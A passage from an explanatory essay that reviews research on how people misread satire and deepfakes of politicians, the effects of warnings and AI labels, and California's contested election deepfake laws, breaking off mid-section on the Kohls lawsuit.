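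The gap between the parties also has explanations unrelated to satire. Using the same 12 rounds, Garrett and Bond (2021) found in *Conservatives’ susceptibility to political misperceptions* that conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true political claims from false ones. Conservatives were also more inclined to call any claim true, which alone would raise their belief in the Bee's items. Ohio State News explains that the news itself contributed too. A separate group of people rated 46% of the viral falsehoods as good for conservatives and 23% as good for liberals.

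People can also misread a joke against their own side. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* reviews research on why satire is sometimes easier to believe than other false content. Understanding satire takes effort and knowledge of the events, and satirists are often ambiguous on purpose. Most people dislike seeing their own group ridiculed, and they can avoid the discomfort by taking the satire as support for the position it mocks. The comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit on television, and researchers found that conservatives regularly took the performance as his sincere opinion. Trump may have made a similar mistake when he posted the Gaza video, if he took the golden statue as a compliment.

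### A humour flag on posts that were not jokes

Garrett and Poulsen also tested whether a notice could stop people believing false posts. *Flagging false Facebook posts as satire helps reduce belief* (2019), Ohio State's account of the work, describes two experiments. The first, in early 2018, had 218 participants from across the United States. They answered a questionnaire that included two false claims: that people had cast millions of illegal votes in the 2016 presidential election, and that Russia had tampered with the vote tallies to get Trump elected. Republicans were more likely to believe the first claim, and Democrats the second.

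The researchers then asked participants to sign in to Facebook, supposedly to give access to their profiles. This was a ruse. Two weeks later the participants saw two posts, which the researchers presented as real content from their own feeds but had made themselves. Each post repeated one of the false claims. A participant saw both posts with the same kind of flag underneath, or with none:

- fact-checkers disputed the post;
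- other Facebook users like the participant disputed it;
- the post came from a humour, parody or hoax site.

People who saw either of the "disputed" flags believed the claims as much as they had two weeks before, and were still likely to say they would share them. The humour flag reduced both belief and willingness to share. A second experiment, with a more varied sample of 610 people, used a similar design and had the same general results. None of the flags made people believe a claim more firmly.

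Garrett suspected that the humour flag worked because it explained why the claim was false. "People respond to stories," he said, and simply calling a claim false doesn't give them one. He suggested that labelling a post as foreign propaganda might likewise work better than labelling it false.

This is plausible, but the title of the researchers' paper suggests another explanation by calling the notices "self-identified humor warnings". With a fact-checker's flag, readers have to trust the fact-checker over the source. With the humour flag, the source itself has apparently admitted that the story is invented, so readers don't have to choose whom to believe. A third possibility is that some participants may have reacted mainly to the word "hoax", since "humour, parody or hoax" covers both jokes and deliberate deception.

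The posts were also not satire, since many people made both claims about the 2016 election seriously. The experiments therefore show what happens when readers are wrongly told that a serious falsehood came from a joke site. A reader who sees a real joke labelled as satire has other clues and may need the label less. Such a label would probably still help, particularly with deadpan material, but these experiments did not test that.

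The studies also could not test Mann's main complaint about labels, because participants saw a claim about illegal votes rather than a joke. Mann told Campus Reform that labelling satire "often ruins the joke", and that the proposal exaggerated the danger of "a few people without a sense of humor" missing it. Poulsen answered that "the best jokes are still funny even when you know they're jokes". Ohio State News reports that users valued the warnings but thought the source less credible when they saw one, which would matter more to a newspaper than to a joke site.

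Mann also asked who would decide which sites got a label, and said the Bee would not trust Facebook, Google or Twitter to do it honestly. He had in mind a recent quarrel with Snopes, which had just introduced a "Labeled Satire" rating, explaining that people often misapply the word. The Bee took this as a hint that its satire was only a pretence. Satirists avoid this problem if they label their own work, but Mann's objection is stronger if a platform or a law imposes the label.

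### From sentences to video

The Ohio State studies are about text. A synthetic image can be easier to mistake for real than a one-line claim because it looks like evidence that the event happened, but it also gives viewers more clues to whether it is real, in the face, the setting and, in a video, the voice.

In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) compared these effects in five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. They presented genuine and fabricated speeches by Trump and Joe Biden in different forms. In the first experiment, participants who guessed would have been right about 50% of the time.

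| What participants got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video without subtitles | 64% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% |
| Audio | 81% |
| Video with sound, no subtitles | 86% |

The clues mattered more than the appearance of evidence. Participants relied more on how a speaker said something than on the words themselves. This gives Mann's argument some support, since a transcript is close to the bare statements that the Ohio State respondents judged. It also suggests that viewers lose a lot when someone turns a video into a still, as happened with the snoring Trump.

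In 2021, Barari and colleagues tested six political deepfakes and found that people were no better or worse at judging them as video than as audio or text. Groh and colleagues wondered whether some participants had noticed visual distortions or signs of satire, such as facial expressions and comic timing, that suggested a video was fake.

Their second experiment partly tests this. It included 12 of the earlier deepfakes, some of them satirical speeches and others open discussions of synthetic media, alongside serious speeches by the two presidents. Participants correctly identified the earlier deepfakes 83% of the time. They did equally well on serious deepfakes voiced by an actor, but reached only 72% when software had produced the voice. Within the earlier set, they spotted the two fakes of Trump 97% of the time, more often than any others in the experiment, but identified two other deepfakes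 less than 75% of the time. Comic timing may have given away the Trump videos, but people clearly don't recognise every fake that contains a joke.

Participants in this experiment said only whether a speech was fake, not whether it was a joke. The results therefore do not show whether people judged a speech fake because Trump's timing made them laugh or because of how his lips moved.

In the fifth experiment, 200 participants were asked only what came to mind, which is closer to scrolling through a feed, where no researcher asks whether a video is genuine. They voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos with sound, 6% of the real ones and 7.3% of the fake transcripts. The fake videos had software-generated voices, like those that participants in the second experiment had identified as fake 72% of the time when asked directly. Some people may have had doubts that they didn't write down,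 but the drop is large enough that the usual detection scores seem to overstate how often people notice fakes in everyday viewing.

Suspicion also varied with age. Participants in their thirties voiced suspicion of 43% of the fakes, compared with 31% for people in their twenties or forties, 25% for those in their fifties and 20% for those aged 60 or over. Groh and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and some groups were small, with only 24 people in their fifties. The figures again measure suspicion of fabrication, not recognition of humour.

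These videos date from 2023 or earlier, and most show a person facing the camera. Technical flaws are less useful for identifying newer synthetic material. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites recent tests with text, images and audio in which people did only slightly better than guessing.

### A fake recording in Sudan

People can reject a fake because of who posted it, without noticing that it is fake. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined reactions to a recording that circulated during Sudan's civil war. Jonny Gould, whom Mohamed describes as an Israeli news presenter, posted it in March 2024. In it, the army's leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly discussed attacking civilians and occupying their homes. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated.

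Mohamed classified 106 of the most liked comments and found that 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust. The distrust could be of the recording or of Gould's story about it, and the most common reason was hostility to Gould as a source. Some commenters disputed claims in the caption, such as the description of al-Burhan as head of the Muslim Brotherhood.

Mohamed writes that AI use came up in only 10.3% of the comments. This looks like a share of the theme labels, not of comments, because each distrusting comment could receive up to three labels and the percentages for all the themes add up to about 100. The percentages fit a total of 146 labels, 15 of them for AI use. If so, about 14% of all the comments, or 17% of the distrusting ones, would have mentioned AI. This small correction doesn't change Mohamed's main point that few people said they rejected the recording because it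 was artificial.

The same calculation changes the 82.1% figure more, because it gives 24 "distrusting" comments whose writers accepted the recording as real and objected only to Gould's interpretation. One writer argued that the buildings stood near military sites, so the army might as well use them. Adding the ten trusting comments means that about a third of the sample apparently took the fake as real. However, the most-liked comments are not a sample of listeners, and Mohamed warns against inferring too much about beliefs from them.

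Gould was not joking, so this case does not show whether people recognise satire. It does suggest that much of the public's resistance to fakes comes from their view of the person posting them. Viewers can lose that reason for doubt when a page they like reposts a joke.

Mohamed describes one case in which the audience probably saw a joke or a warning without its explanation. Members of the Sudanese public have made their own deepfakes, either as sarcasm or to show what the technology can do. In March 2024, one such recording depicted the paramilitary commander known as Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. It had been declared AI-generated, but people later shared it as authentic, and national television also broadcast it.

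The commenters were no easier to persuade when a politician wrongly blamed AI. Mubarak Ardol said in July 2023 that a leaked recording of him was a deepfake, though investigators found it genuine. He was seeking the *liar's dividend*, the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, but 91.4% of the comments Mohamed examined expressed distrust of his statement and only 1.9% expressed acceptance. One commenter told Ardol that he wasn't important enough to fake, and many thought the recording contained too many inside jokes and too much local slang for AI to have made it.

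### Comic deepfakes and the people who thanked them

The best evidence of people misreading comic deepfakes of politicians comes from Ukraine. *How easy it is to manipulate us*, an analysis on the Ukrainian site Texty, covers more than 10,000 comments on four popular TikTok videos. The videos' maker put the faces of the politicians Oleh Liashko and Yuriy Lutsenko on soldiers supposedly at the front. The faces barely blinked and sometimes sat crookedly on the head.

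| What the comment suggested | Share |
|---|---|
| Admired or thanked the politician | At least 20% |
| Praised either the politician or the video's maker | 4% |
| Understood the joke | 23% |
| Accused the politician of staging the scene, but missed the deepfake | 12% |
| Unclear | 41% |

Some of the admirers wished the politicians a guardian angel. They may have been joking, and the researchers considered this but decided that 2,000 trolls under four videos would be too many. That is not fully convincing, because ironic praise is easy to write and people like to join in. The accusers are better evidence. They pointed out that Bakhmut had no sand, or that the supposed soldier's hands were too clean, and few people would go to that trouble for a video they knew to be a face-swap. They had noticed that something was false but wrongly concluded that the politician had posed in a real trench.

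Excluding unclear and ambiguous comments, nearly six in ten commenters did not recognise the deepfake. That share covers only people who chose to comment, and those who got the joke may have had less to say. The videos had also spread well beyond the channel's followers, and new viewers had little to help them recognise the deepfakes. The TikTok profile had no biography, while on what seems to be the same maker's YouTube channel, the videos were described as mostly humorous and made with AI.

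Few experiments have used satirical deepfakes. Lu and Yuan (2024), in *I know it's a deepfake*, came closest to a direct test. In two experiments, 2,808 people in the United States watched deepfake parodies of politicians taking opposing positions on climate change, with or without an AI disclaimer at the start. The disclaimer affected how well they understood the video and whether they recognised it as parody, so viewers evidently also draw conclusions about a video's purpose from an AI label.

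Another experiment, described in Scherer's *Funny deepfake videos can reduce misinformation beliefs*, varied the style of humour. Each of the 1,346 participants watched one of four videos of Trump. In three, a deepfake Trump took back false statements about wind energy; one was serious, one cuttingly satirical and one gently humorous. The fourth was a genuine video on another subject. All three deepfakes reduced belief in the false statements, and the gentle version worked best among people who liked Trump. Nearly 80% of participants recognised the video as fake. However, the researchers were interested in beliefs about windmills, and the 80% figure does not show whether viewers of the two comic versions knew they were meant to be funny.

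No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people satirical synthetic images of politicians, asked separately whether each is synthetic and whether it is a joke, and compared the answers by age, party and style of humour. Evidence on age is especially limited. The Washington Times (2026), in a report on older voters and deepfakes, relies on research from the 2016 election, when Facebook users aged 65 and over were seven times more likely than those under 30 to share links to fake news sites. Sharing a link to an invented article differs from misunderstanding a satirical image, and the people who were 65 then are 75 now. Researchers apparently haven't tested Zach Henry's claim about grandparents and White House memes, though they could.

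## Experiments on viewers who are told that a video is fake

Viewers who know that a video is fake may still think worse of the person in it. To test this, researchers have told people that a video is a deepfake and then asked what they believe about the person in it. The main experiments published in 2025 and 2026 used serious fakes, such as invented confessions and extremist speeches, so their results may not hold for jokes.

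### A confession in a bar

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, report three experiments from the University of Bristol. They preregistered the hypotheses and planned analyses for all three. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a local official named John Carter admits taking a bribe. An actor played Carter, who is fictional, and the researchers made the deepfake by putting another actor's face on the footage.

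Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group got no warning and saw the genuine recording with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for somebody who ignores a fake video and has no other evidence.

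In the first experiment, which had 175 participants, the warned viewers gave an average rating of 0.87 and the control group gave −0.40. The gap was 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect by the conventions of psychology. Warned viewers were also more inclined to think Carter unfit for public office.

The second experiment had 275 participants and more groups. Some people saw the deepfake without a warning, and others saw it with only a generic warning that deepfakes exist. The researchers also showed the genuine confession with each kind of warning, so the specific warning was sometimes false.

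| | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake: average guilt rating | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Deepfake: judged Carter guilty because of the video | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Genuine video: average guilt rating | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Genuine video: judged Carter guilty because of the video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

Compared with the control group's average of −0.29, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning, so the specific warning reduced the video's effect by a little over 60%. Because each group had only 34 to 48 members, the true proportion could be quite different.

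The generic warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much, but it didn't make viewers more likely to call the video a deepfake. It also weakened the effect of the genuine confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may make people doubt all videos.

In the third experiment, 223 people in the UK watched a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confess that someone had seen her eating meat. This time the researchers generated the whole deepfake with AI. Viewers who had read the specific warning rated whether it had happened at 1.04 on average, compared with 2.00 for unwarned viewers of the genuine version. The experiment had no control group, so the researchers could compare the 1.04 only with the midpoint of the scale.

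Some warned viewers may have distrusted the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. This group included some viewers in the second experiment who had read only the generic warning. About half of the group (64 of 129 across the three experiments) still judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

The paper's abstract says that "most participants" relied on a deepfake despite an explicit warning. Of the 159 people who saw a deepfake after the specific warning, 84 relied on it, a bare majority. In the second experiment, slightly under half did.

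Viewers who recognised the fakes also gave the warning little credit. In the third experiment, 30 of the 50 warned viewers thought the video was a deepfake. Of these, 24 cited something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. As synthetic video improves, viewers will find fewer defects and have to depend more on warnings that many of them seem not to trust.

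### Guilt in a made-up story

These participants were judging a fictional man in a fictional deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky call this "nested fiction" and accept that it may have affected the results. Someone who watches a crime film knows that an actor is playing the murderer but will still say that the character did it, and some participants may have judged Carter in the same way. The researchers say that nobody's written explanation showed confusion about this. That is only mildly reassuring, because people who judged him as a character in a story would have had no reason to mention it.

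Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, repeated the test on a larger scale in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). Each of their two experiments had 1,250 participants in the UK, who read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake podcast interview in which a witness named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. The warning was that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

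In both experiments, warned viewers thought Whittaker less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who saw no video did. The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6% in the second, leaving aside the effects of the other factors the researchers varied.

The comparison with people who saw no video is not entirely fair, since nothing they read accused Whittaker. In the first experiment, the researchers also scored participants' summaries of the incident. Someone who mentioned the accusation only to doubt it got a higher guilt score than someone who had never heard of it. But the second experiment used only direct ratings and had much the same result, so the scoring cannot fully explain the difference.

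The second experiment also tested whether the warning would work better if the witness had a bad reputation. A voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The bad reputation lowered guilt ratings, but the reputation and the warning together removed only about half of the influence that the video had with the respected witness and no warning. A parody account's name gives viewers a reason to doubt the video's maker. The experiment discredited only the person in the video, so its results don't show how well such a name works.

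Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation lingered because the warning removed the only suspect without supplying another. People dislike gaps in a story and may fill them with information they know is unreliable. Garrett similarly suggested that the humour flag worked in the Ohio State experiments because it showed readers why a claim was false. A satire label also explains why the video exists, so it might reduce the lingering effect more than the word "deepfake" does, but these experiments did not test that.

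### Pelosi and Buma

Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of nested fiction. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Communication Research, 2026), Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic member of the US Congress, and Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys over a week in 2021. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

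Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a fake one. The fake Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol and suggested that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. The fake Buma gave an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Both fake speeches contradicted what the politicians were known for, and participants in both countries found them far less believable than the genuine videos.

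Viewers' opinions of Pelosi and Buma fell anyway. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician beforehand, while opponents' ratings were already too low to fall much further. Americans who saw the fake Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, but they did not find the video more believable or become more sympathetic to the riot.

Petrova reports the direction of these changes but not their size, and gives only group averages. A group can find a video unbelievable on average even if a minority believes it, and that minority might account for much of the fall in support. The Bristol researchers analysed people who accepted the warning separately, so their study is better evidence that recognising a video as fake is not enough to prevent its influence, although it used a fictional politician.

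Some participants read a fact-check immediately after the video. The fact-check made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not restore Pelosi's reputation. According to Petrova, the fact-checks refuted the statements in the videos point by point. They may have spent more words on why the statements were wrong than on the fact that Pelosi never made them, which could help explain why her reputation did not recover, but this is a guess. Another group read advice on spotting false news before watching, but it had almost no effect.

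By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded without further correction. In an election campaign, people could see the same fake again before the damage faded, or see it for the first time the night before they voted.

Fact-checks worked better in another experiment. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice on 2,085 participants. The videos substantially harmed reputations, but according to the paper's subtitle, the effects were "reducible through journalistic fact checks". The two results may differ because a fact-check of a scandal can deny a specific event, whereas one about an extremist speech has to repair a general impression. The Pelosi experiment alone therefore doesn't show that corrections cannot help a politician.

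### Deepfakes compared with cheaper methods

All this might suggest that AI video is unusually powerful, but the evidence for that is mixed. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians one of four social media posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission:

- an authentic video;
- the same video with a misleading caption;
- a "cheapfake", which supported the false claim through simple editing;
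- a deepfake, in which she stated the false claim herself.

The researchers measured credibility separately from misperception, which they define as holding a false belief about the facts. The deepfake and the cheapfake both had low credibility, yet both caused a misperception. Simple editing without AI could therefore mislead people, but only the deepfake also harmed participants' view of von der Leyen.

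The post with the misleading caption resembles the Macron case, in which Facebook pages attached a satirical story to real footage of Macron wiping his hands. This kind of post doesn't require editing the footage, and an AI label would not apply to it.

Researchers at University College Cork, led by Gillian Murphy, compared deepfakes with written versions of the same stories. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes one study, in which an undergraduate with no special training used publicly available tools to make fakes of the Irish politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* reports a larger study, in which the fake politicians said something damaging about housing. In both studies, the researchers mixed the fakes with real news and asked participants whether they remembered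 each story.

| | 443 participants | Over 2,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| "Remembered" the fake story after reading text | 6% | 22% |
| "Remembered" it after a deepfake | 14%, or 25% for a version made with a paid service | 23% |
| Intention to vote for the politician | Harris: down 23% for the paid version and 31% for audio; McDonald: no effect | Down 4% after video and 13% after text |
| Identified the fake once asked | 76% to 78% | 78% for video and 83% for text |

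The smaller study suggests that deepfakes create more false memories than text, but the difference almost disappears in the larger one. The larger study also found that text reduced support for the politicians more than deepfakes did. Dan, by contrast, found substantial damage from fake videos but not from text alone. The results may differ because the stories did: a politician's supposed remark about housing has nearly the same effect in writing, while a scandal may depend more on being seen.

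Other comparisons also suggest caution about assuming that visual disinformation is more convincing than other kinds, including the earlier test by Barari, Lucas and Munger in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) tested text, AI-generated stills and real videos placed in a false context on 982 Americans. The visual formats did not consistently outperform text. The misleading real videos were more credible when the subject was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but not when it was the disappearance of the airliner MH370.

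These results limit the claim that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive, but they don't contradict the Bristol finding. The Irish participants did not know while watching that a story was fake, and most could identify it when asked. In the smaller study, a third also called a true story false, so some of their success may have come from suspecting every story once the researchers suggested that some might be fake.

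The comparison with text suggests that once a satirical video has lost the cues that mark it as a joke, a repost containing only a sentence about what the politician supposedly said may do as much harm as the video.

### Labels as a verdict on the claim

Platforms usually mark synthetic images with a short label rather than a warning on a separate screen. People can remember such labels. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled as real or a deepfake. Afterwards, participants correctly recalled the status of 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos.

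Participants may have guessed some of their answers. The fake statements ranged from plausible ones to a proposal to rename the White House something "more politically correct", which a participant could reject without remembering any label. Viewers who remember a label may also still be influenced by the video, as were half of the Bristol viewers who accepted that a video was fake.

A label's effect on belief depends on the claim that comes with the image. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, first held focus groups with 18 people from the European Union and the United States. Participants thought labels would help protect people from deception, which is the usual assumption in discussions of labels, but they doubted how well labels would work in practice.

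The researchers then asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with images. True and false claims each appeared with both AI-generated and human-made images. An earlier experiment had used only misleading AI images, so it could not show how labels affect harmless posts or misinformation with an ordinary photograph.

As intended, the labels made participants less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated images. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have taken the label to mean that the claim was false, although it described only the image.

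The increased belief in unlabelled falsehoods resembles what psychologists call the implied truth effect. When some posts carry misinformation warnings, people may assume that the others have passed a check. With AI labels, they might assume that an unlabelled photograph is real and that its caption is therefore true. But a caption can be true or false whether the picture is real or synthetic.

### A joke marked "AI" but not "satire"

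Both side effects could cause problems for satire. Suppose the picture of the transport minister's helicopter circulates with an AI label but without Tarmac Tatler's caption, and the roads really are full of potholes. Viewers who take the label to mean that the whole message is false may dismiss the true complaint about the roads along with the invented flight. The Schumer advert carried the same risk because it put a genuine quotation into labelled footage.

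When a platform labels synthetic images, people may find jokes that use real photographs more credible than before, because those jokes get no AI label. Le Gorafi's story about Macron is a likely example.

Viewers can also infer a motive from a label's wording. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study in which people associated "AI Generated" only with the use of AI, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. The Bristol warnings used the word "deepfake". The same wording on a parody could make viewers more likely to mistake it for an attempted forgery.

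*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a system that lets people disclose their use of AI in more detail. They can mark the parts of an image they altered, name the technique and give a purpose. A satirist could presumably give satire as the purpose, so viewers would learn from the same notice how the picture was made and that it was meant as satire.

LeeYouk tested the system with 15 people who made posts and 15 who viewed them. Viewers used the disclosures to judge trustworthiness, but those who thought well of a disclosure did not always trust what the image showed. The posts concerned the conflict between the United States and Iran, so the test provides little evidence about jokes. A busy viewer may also read none of the details in a disclosure.

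LeeYouk also summarises research showing that labels about AI origin reduce belief in misleading posts but have little effect on whether people intend to engage with them. This is good for satirists who want an audience, but it also means that a labelled joke may keep spreading and could lose its label each time someone copies it.

Even a viewer who knows that a video is synthetic and a joke may think less of its target afterwards. Satirists usually want to lower the audience's opinion of someone, so this effect is not necessarily an error. Viewers are mistaken when they keep a false belief about the facts, such as that Talarico supports surgery he has said he opposes. The fall in Pelosi's ratings was unfair because she had said nothing of the kind, but the same fall after a fair joke about something she had done would be the effect the satirist intended.

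Researchers testing satire for lingering effects would therefore need to measure factual beliefs and opinions separately. The fakes in the Bristol, Pelosi and Buma, von der Leyen and Irish experiments were all serious, as were those used by Spearing and colleagues and by Dan. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that most earlier experiments on deepfake warnings relied on a satirical video already in circulation, and they doubt that the results apply to serious fakes. It is equally doubtful that results from serious fakes apply to satire. An obviously comic performance might leave viewers with fewer false beliefs than a solemn confession, or it might be easier to remember and so leave more.

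### Genuine videos dismissed as fake

Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a real video as a deepfake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel of the University of Würzburg tested whether politicians can benefit from encouraging this mistake. In early 2024, they showed 182 German-speaking participants real footage of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut. Both politicians slurred their words in the footage. Participants were asked to imagine a social media post alleging that the speaker was drunk, then read an invented reply in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

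| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Reply calls the video a deepfake | Reply apologises |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Phelan's video is manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Comey's video is manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The false denial helped Phelan. Which reply participants read accounted for about 22% of the variation in leadership ratings and 11% of the variation in suspicion of the video. Even participants who read his apology were, on average, almost exactly undecided about whether his genuine video was manipulated.

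Participants rated the politicians 1.22 points higher after a denial than after an apology. But in the researchers' analysis, greater suspicion of the video accounted for only 0.20 points of this difference, about one-sixth. Much of the rest may be a penalty for apologising, because an apology confirms the embarrassing behaviour. The experiment had no group in which the politician said nothing, so it cannot show whether lying is better than silence.

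This may explain why lying seemed to help politicians less in earlier experiments. Grohmann and colleagues describe experiments by Schiff and colleagues (2025) in which politicians who falsely blamed misinformation for a written report of a scandal gained more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. When the evidence was a video, a general appeal to uncertainty gained no more support than silence, though there was some sign that blaming political opponents helped. The video experiments did not include an apology for comparison. Participants already knew some of the videos, which would have made those videos harder to dismiss.

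False warnings can make people trust a genuine video less, but they don't do so reliably. In the Bristol experiments, some participants read a false warning before watching a genuine video. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the third, it had no clear effect on belief in Amelia Palmer's confession or on suspicion of the video.

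The Würzburg participants were mostly students with no stake in Texas or Connecticut politics, and few probably knew the politicians. Commenters in Sudan, who knew Mubarak Ardol and the slang in the leaked recording, overwhelmingly rejected his claim that it was a deepfake. A denial probably works best on people who know little about the person making it. Denials had no measurable effect on the Würzburg participants' general trust in the media, although those who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less.

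A well-known comic fake could make such a denial more plausible. After the AI video of Trump snoring at the correspondents' dinner, a spokesman could more easily blame AI for genuine footage in which the president's eyes appeared closed. Neither the Würzburg nor the Bristol researchers tested for this effect.

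## The Kamala Harris parody and California's two deepfake laws

In September 2024 California enacted AB 2839, a law requiring a disclaimer on satirical deepfakes about elections. A federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later and ruled it unconstitutional in August 2025. A companion law on platforms, AB 2655, was struck down that month for a different reason. The lawsuit over both laws began with an AI parody of Kamala Harris that spread without its parody label.

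### A parody and its repost

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a spoof campaign advert for Harris, then the US vice-president and a candidate for president. It combined real clips of her at rallies and news conferences with an AI imitation of her voice. According to Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025), a brief by lawyers for Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs, the fake Harris thanks Joe Biden for exposing "his senility at the debate" and admits that she doesn't "know the first thing about running the country".

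Kohls had labelled the video as parody. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted it there the same day without the label, and it went viral. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Kohls's lawyers say his satirical videos have been viewed millions of times, but that figure covers more than this video and does not show how many people were fooled. Viewers of Musk's copy had to recognise the joke from the words, because the pictures were real and gave them little help.

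Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a screenshot of a news story about Musk's repost. He wrote that such a video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. Musk replied that parody was legal in America, jokingly citing a "renowned world authority" with a rude name.

Newsom signed AB 2839, AB 2655 and a third law on political adverts on 17 September. *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024) presents them as protection against disinformation that undermines public trust. On X, Newsom announced that he had just made the Harris video illegal in California. Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian lawyer who blogs about politics, discovered the video through his post and wanted to repost it, but held back because of one of the new laws.

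Kohls sued within minutes of the signing. Rickert, The Babylon Bee, X and the video platform Rumble joined the case later. The satirists' lawyers say that an early version of AB 2839 exempted satire and parody, and that the state Senate removed the exemption after Newsom's July post. The lawyers had an interest in portraying the law as an attack on one video, but Newsom's posts support their account.

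### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 applied to a post only if it met all of these conditions:

1. It contained *materially deceptive* content, meaning pictures or sound that someone had deliberately created or altered digitally and that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record".
2. It was an advert or another "election communication". This second term covered almost any public message about a candidate or about voting, including an ordinary social media post.
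3. It showed a candidate, an elected official or an elections official doing or saying something they had not, or misrepresented voting equipment.
4. It was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to falsely undermine confidence in the result.
5. The person distributed it knowingly and with malice.
6. The person distributed it in the 120 days before an election. For content about elections officials and voting equipment, the period continued for up to 60 days afterwards.

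The definition of materially deceptive content depended on whether a viewer would take the content for a genuine recording. It did not require the use of AI, so it also covered ordinary photo editing. It also did not mention humour, which the law dealt with separately through an exemption.

To qualify for that exemption, satire had to carry the words "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with "image", "video" or "audio" in the blank. The label had to be easy to read and at least as large as the largest other text in the picture. In a video, it had to stay on screen for the whole video. If this rule had applied to Tarmac Tatler's helicopter picture, all 11 words would have had to be at least as large as the date on the road sign.

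The required sentence tells viewers that someone altered the content and that it is a joke. It has to appear in the image itself, so a screenshot or a single frame would normally keep it. However, "manipulated" is a poor word to use, because people in the labelling research that Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite associated it with intent to mislead.

Candidates, campaign committees, elections officials and any "recipient" (anyone who had seen or heard the content) could sue over a violation. They could ask a court to stop the content's distribution or to award damages, including from someone who had only reposted it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) notes that the law helped plaintiffs by making courts give priority to requests to stop distribution, and helped defendants by requiring plaintiffs to prove their case by "clear and convincing evidence",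 a higher standard than in most civil cases.

AB 2839 exempted internet platforms, but AB 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, covered them. According to his office's *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes* (2024), the law mainly required large platforms to remove deceptive digital fakes of candidates and elected officials after a complaint. Platforms also had to label some other content and give users a way to report it. These duties applied only during set periods around elections.

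### Satirists who said their work looked real

In court, the satirists argued that people mistook their work for fact, because they needed to show that AB 2839 threatened them. The state, which wanted to show that the law did not restrict comedy, argued that AB 2839 did not cover parody because parody was not presented as an authentic record.

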